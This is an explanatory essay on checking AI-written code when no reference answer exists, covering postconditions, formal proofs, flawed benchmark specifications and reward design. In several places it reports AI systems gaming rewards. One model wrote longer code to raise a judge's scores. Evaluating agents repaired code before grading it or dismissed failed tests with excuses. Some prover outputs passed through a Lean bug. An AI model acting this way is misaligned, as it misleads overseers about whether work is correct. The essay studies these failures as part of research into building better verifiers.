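A small amount of trusted information seems to prevent much of the damage. In one of the mathematics studies that Gupta and Joshi review, a formal proof checker confirmed majority answers before they earned a reward. Average results across nine benchmarks matched those from training with the true answers. In another study, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. ZeroCoder did well with only ten randomly chosen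 problems, perhaps because it used them to adjust how it selected programs for all the other problems.

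## Stating what a program should do when there is no reference

Even a small amount of trusted information has to come from somebody. For a new task, the only source may be a short request, and that request is often inadequate.

### What a short request leaves open

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to "remove duplicates from the customer list". The agent has to settle several questions that the request doesn't answer:

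- Are two entries duplicates if they share an email address, a name, or every field?
- Does "Ann@example.com" match "ann@example.com"?
- Are two customers without an email address duplicates of each other?
- Which entry stays: the oldest, the newest, or a merged one?
- What happens to the orders attached to a deleted entry?

The owner probably has an opinion on most of these but wouldn't think to write it down. If the program treats all customers without an email address as duplicates and deletes all but one, the owner realizes that the program needed to keep them separate.

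"Remove duplicates" is ambiguous even for plain numbers. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that removing duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could give 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which omits any number that appears more than once.

Some training tasks are vaguer still. *The Verification Horizon* reports one whose entire description was "do-while loop", although its hidden tests also checked two operators unrelated to loops. Another task referred the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. The Qwen team built an agent that inspects each task and rejects those with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Such a filter can only discard an unclear task, not recover what its author wanted.

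Asking the user can establish what a program should do when there is no reference. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, samples several programs for a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user one of these inputs with an output and asks whether the output is right. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user answers no, TiCoder drops the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of generated code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

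TiCoder's questions cover only the points on which the sampled programs differ. If every program merges the customers who have no email address, the user gets no question about them.

### Comparing a program's outputs with each other

A developer who can't say what the right output is may still know how it should change when the input changes. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. If the owner wants one entry per customer, for example, these relations should hold:

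- Adding an exact copy of an existing entry doesn't change which customers remain.
- Running the function on its own output changes nothing.
- Adding a customer whose details are all new makes the result one entry longer.

A tester can check these relations on any customer list without knowing the right result. The first relation also settles the ambiguity in Lahiri's example, because under the other reading, adding a second copy of a customer would remove that customer altogether.

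Relations rule out some wrong programs and miss others. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first two relations and fails only the third. None of the three covers an entry with a known email address and a new name, because the owner hasn't decided what the program should do in that case.

The leap-year function shows how much the choice of relation matters. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so the function must give the same answer for any year and the year 400 years later. A function that only checks divisibility by 4 passes this test for every year, since 400 is itself divisible by 4. A better relation is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years, which the faulty function fails because it counts 100.

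This relation would expose the mistake even if all of a model's sampled functions shared it, whereas comparing the functions with each other would not. But if a weak set of relations were used as a training reward, the model could learn to satisfy them with trivial solutions, such as returning the empty list.

### Conditions on the result

A postcondition is a statement about a program's input and output that must be true after every successful run. For a function that sorts numbers, two lines of Python are enough:

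```python
assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
assert Counter(result) == Counter(numbers)
```

The first line requires the output to be in order. On its own, it accepts an empty list for any input, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The second line requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Together, the two lines accept every correct result and reject every wrong one, without anyone having to work out an expected output.

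Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, tested whether models can write such conditions from a description in plain language. They called the task nl2postcond. A condition counted as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test input. Correctness alone means little, because the condition "true" is correct for every program. The researchers therefore also measured how many wrong programs each condition could detect:

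$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{wrong programs that violate the condition on some test input}}{\text{all wrong programs}}$$

Suppose that of five wrong sorting programs, two return lists that are out of order and three return ordered lists with elements missing. The first line of the sorting condition scores 2/5 because it catches only the unordered lists, and the two lines together score 5/5. To get wrong programs for their experiment, Endres and colleagues had language models attempt each task and kept the attempts that failed, since these mistakes are more natural than ones made by swapping operators at random.

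In the best settings, GPT-4 produced a correct condition for 96% of HumanEval problems, and correct conditions detected 81% of the wrong programs on average. Conditions meant to capture the whole task were sometimes wrong where simpler ones were right. For example, one task was to replace single spaces with underscores and longer runs of spaces with a hyphen. GPT-4's full condition was incorrect, but its simple condition, that the result contains no spaces, was correct and would catch some bugs. On real Java projects, the generated conditions caught 64 historical bugs, or one in eight according to Lahiri.

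These measurements need a reference solution, which a new task doesn't have. Lahiri describes a check that needs only a few example inputs with their correct outputs. The condition should accept each correct output and reject altered versions of it. In one case, a model wrote a condition for finding the elements that two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. The automatic check exposed this gap, and the fix was to also require the result to contain every shared element.

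The same method works on a large scale. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,006 programming-contest problems with formal specifications that experts had reviewed. When the researchers ran the postconditions on wrong outputs, 60 postconditions accepted at least one. For example, one problem asks for the first and last positions of a value in a list, and its postcondition accepted −9 and −8.

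Randomly altered outputs are often too easy for a specification to reject. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, instead had a strong model write programs that satisfy a flawed specification but return wrong results. They added these results to the tests of VERINA, a benchmark for verified code. GPT-5.5's score then fell from 68.78% to 44.44% for writing specifications and from 96.83% to 86.24% for writing programs, which suggests that specifications need stronger tests as much as programs do.

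### What a proof establishes

An assertion checks only the runs that happen, while a proof can show that a program satisfies its postcondition on every input the specification allows. In Dafny and in Verus, which verifies Rust code, the programmer writes the conditions and some hints alongside the code, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, people or models write the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

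The most common hint is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. For example, a function can reverse the digits of 123 by moving them one at a time from one number to another. The pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair would give 321. It holds at the start, and each step preserves it. At the end no digits are left to move, so the second number must be the answer.

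A proof checker only has to check the proof it receives, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle here. The checker rejects even a correct program if it comes without a proof.

Models have become much better at writing these proofs. On DafnyBench, where a model restores missing hints, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model improved from about 68% to about 89%. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a set of software proofs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated the VeriContest problems into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems at a median cost of $1.20 each.

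The table compares proving with the other steps on VeriContest.

| Step | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program from a description | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from a description | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 57.16% |
| Prove a given program against a given specification | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 13.82% |
| The same, in Lean | Claude Opus 5.5, as an agent | 100% |
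| Write program, specification and proof from a description | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 6.76% |

Xie and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that both proofs and specifications were bottlenecks. By October, proofs were no longer a bottleneck on this benchmark. Some of the improvement came from the set-up, because Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit and submit each proof up to 40 times, while GPT-5.5 had to get each proof right on the first try. The change of language probably mattered less, because in Verus, Opus 5.5 also proved all but one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

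Serbanuta and colleagues gave the model its specifications, so their result doesn't show that models can write specifications. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk comes from errors in the specification.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark that adapts 161 HumanEval problems to Lean. They judged 80 of its reference specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 48 cases, the mistake was in how people wrote the condition in Lean. People often wrote "and" where they meant "if". For example, "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest element" becomes "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy the second version, because it is false for an empty list whatever the program returns.

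Other mistakes make a specification too weak, so a wrong program can have a valid proof. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 proved programs correct on 104 of CLEVER's tasks, but 34 of these tasks had faults in the formal statement. About a third of the proofs therefore gave no assurance that the program matched the description, though many of the programs may have been right anyway.

CLEVER accepts a model's specification only if the model can prove it equivalent to the reference. This rule rejects valid specifications when a description has several reasonable readings. Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 tasks, according to the agents' own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. Wrong references explain most of the gap. Another 13 tasks had a sound reference that no generated specification matched.

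Listing alternative readings hardly helped. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 tasks, and only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched the reference. The readings differed most often in which inputs the program must handle. A formal language can state that choice precisely, but a reader still can't tell from the task description which choice its author made.

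A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true for reasons unrelated to the task. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion is easy to prove from them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found such statements in widely used collections of mathematics problems in Lean. Its automatic checkers reported 4,833 possible defects, of which 398 came with a machine-checked proof that the statement was false or vacuous. Many involved Lean's conventions for arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and dividing by zero also gives 0. The totals include overlapping versions of the same collections, so they aren't error rates.

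*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for contradictory assumptions. The system replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The test grew out of a case in which a judge found a theorem faithful to the original after it was translated back into ordinary language, even though the theorem's assumptions couldn't all be true.

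However, most wrong statements are not vacuous. The automatic checks in *ProofPatch* (2026) were right about 45 of the 47 statements they flagged, but they found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful ones. The unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, so a reviewer could detect them only by comparing them with the original text.

If a model translates each task into a formal statement during training, translation errors become reward errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates answers to mathematics questions into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 15.5% were wrong, even though a proof checker had verified the proofs.

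### Rewards for web pages, conversations and whole projects

Much of what people want from software is hard to state as a formal condition. The Qwen team tried three other rewards for such work: a judge that operates web pages, users' reactions, and an agent that evaluates whole projects.

For web pages, the team first had a language model score screenshots and source code against a checklist of about 26 items per task. This judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but when comparing two pages it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing answers to the same task, so a judge that ranks models well can still provide a poor reward. When the team trained a model on scores from judges that didn't operate the page, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores.

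The team then built a judge that uses the page:

1. A model reads the request and the page's structure and plans a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge scores the recording and the code against the checklist.

Training with this judge as the reward produced better pages without making their code longer. The team also had a model write four versions of each page and fine-tuned it on the version the judge preferred. The model's score from human evaluators rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automatic benchmark rose by 36 points. The benchmark result is weaker evidence because the benchmark uses the same kind of judge, and rescoring the same recordings could move a rating by up to 26 points. The judge plans all its actions in advance, so it can't follow up on something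 unexpected, and the team acknowledges that it doesn't capture qualities such as how smooth an animation feels.

Users know better than any judge what they wanted. The team collected 125,528 conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model classify each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the replies expressed rejection and only 3.5% approval. Misunderstandings accounted for 21.1% of the complaints and things the assistant had left out for 8.9%, which gives a rough idea of how often a vague request is the problem. Mistakes in carrying out a request that the assistant had understood were more common, at 56.6%.

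The team trained the model on these reactions using Span-KTO. This method raises the probability of the stretches of work that users approved of and lowers the probability of those they rejected, both relative to a frozen copy of the model. The table compares Span-KTO with ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations.

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
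| Aone-bench (internal) | 14.8% | 28.1% |

Simply leaving out the rejected work lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because most of the steps in a rejected piece are still sound.

User feedback misses some bugs because users can reject only what they notice. When an engineer moves on to the next request, the data doesn't show whether the code was correct or the engineer missed a bug. Senior engineers also catch more than most people would. A model trained harder on such reactions could learn to write code that looks right even when it is wrong, which would lead to false positives.

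The third reward is for building a whole project from a written specification. An evaluating agent turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives the project an overall score. The first versions of this agent judged code by reading it without running it, and missed projects that couldn't start. Some repaired the code before grading it or dismissed failed tests with excuses.

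The team measured the agent against the original projects' test suites. For each of 104 tasks, the agent had to pick the best of up to four attempts. Revising the instructions raised its success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a further, more detailed set of rules lowered it to 59.6%. The rate was 70.4% with Claude Opus 4.7 in place of Qwen's model.

Using the agent to select training examples helped a little. A model fine-tuned on 9,139 selected attempts scored 23.52, compared with 21.61 for the same number of randomly chosen attempts. Training on all 19,050 attempts gave 24.75, so selecting attempts with the agent helped less than using about twice as much data. The team didn't use the agent as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model could have found the agent's weaknesses.

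### Whether a fixed reward can last

The Qwen team concludes from these experiments and its work on monitoring shortcuts that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. Its results support this for rewards that approximate what people want but have not stated. The team had to keep adding new shortcuts to its monitor's list, and a model learned to get inflated scores from judges that only looked at its pages.

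*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem in support, but the theorem isn't an argument against proofs, and none of the paper's experiments used a proof as the reward. If a sorting function must come with a proof of both postconditions, it can't meet that requirement and return a wrong list, however capable the model that wrote it. The model does stop learning from this reward once every attempt succeeds, because GRPO provides no training signal when all rewards are equal, but a harder task fixes that without a new verifier.

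A proof can still be unreliable if the checking software has a bug or the specification is weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear to succeed without a proper check by the kernel. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, passed because of this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. A weak specification is the more serious risk, because better models are also better at finding programs that satisfy its wording and nothing more. Bai and colleagues built their tests by finding such programs.

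The Qwen team's claim is therefore too broad for sorting but about right for the customer list. In a narrow enough field, people can write down everything that matters. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which has turned the written standards for 20 network message formats into formal descriptions and generated provably correct code from them. Lahiri argues that for most other software, only the user can say whether a specification is right, and that researchers don't yet know what a postcondition should look like for software such as a program that responds to events as they arrive.

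Formal specifications have one practical advantage over judges. When Xie and colleagues strengthened the postcondition that had accepted −9 and −8 as positions, they closed that gap for every later model. Warning a judge about long code gives no such guarantee, because the next model may find another way to score well.
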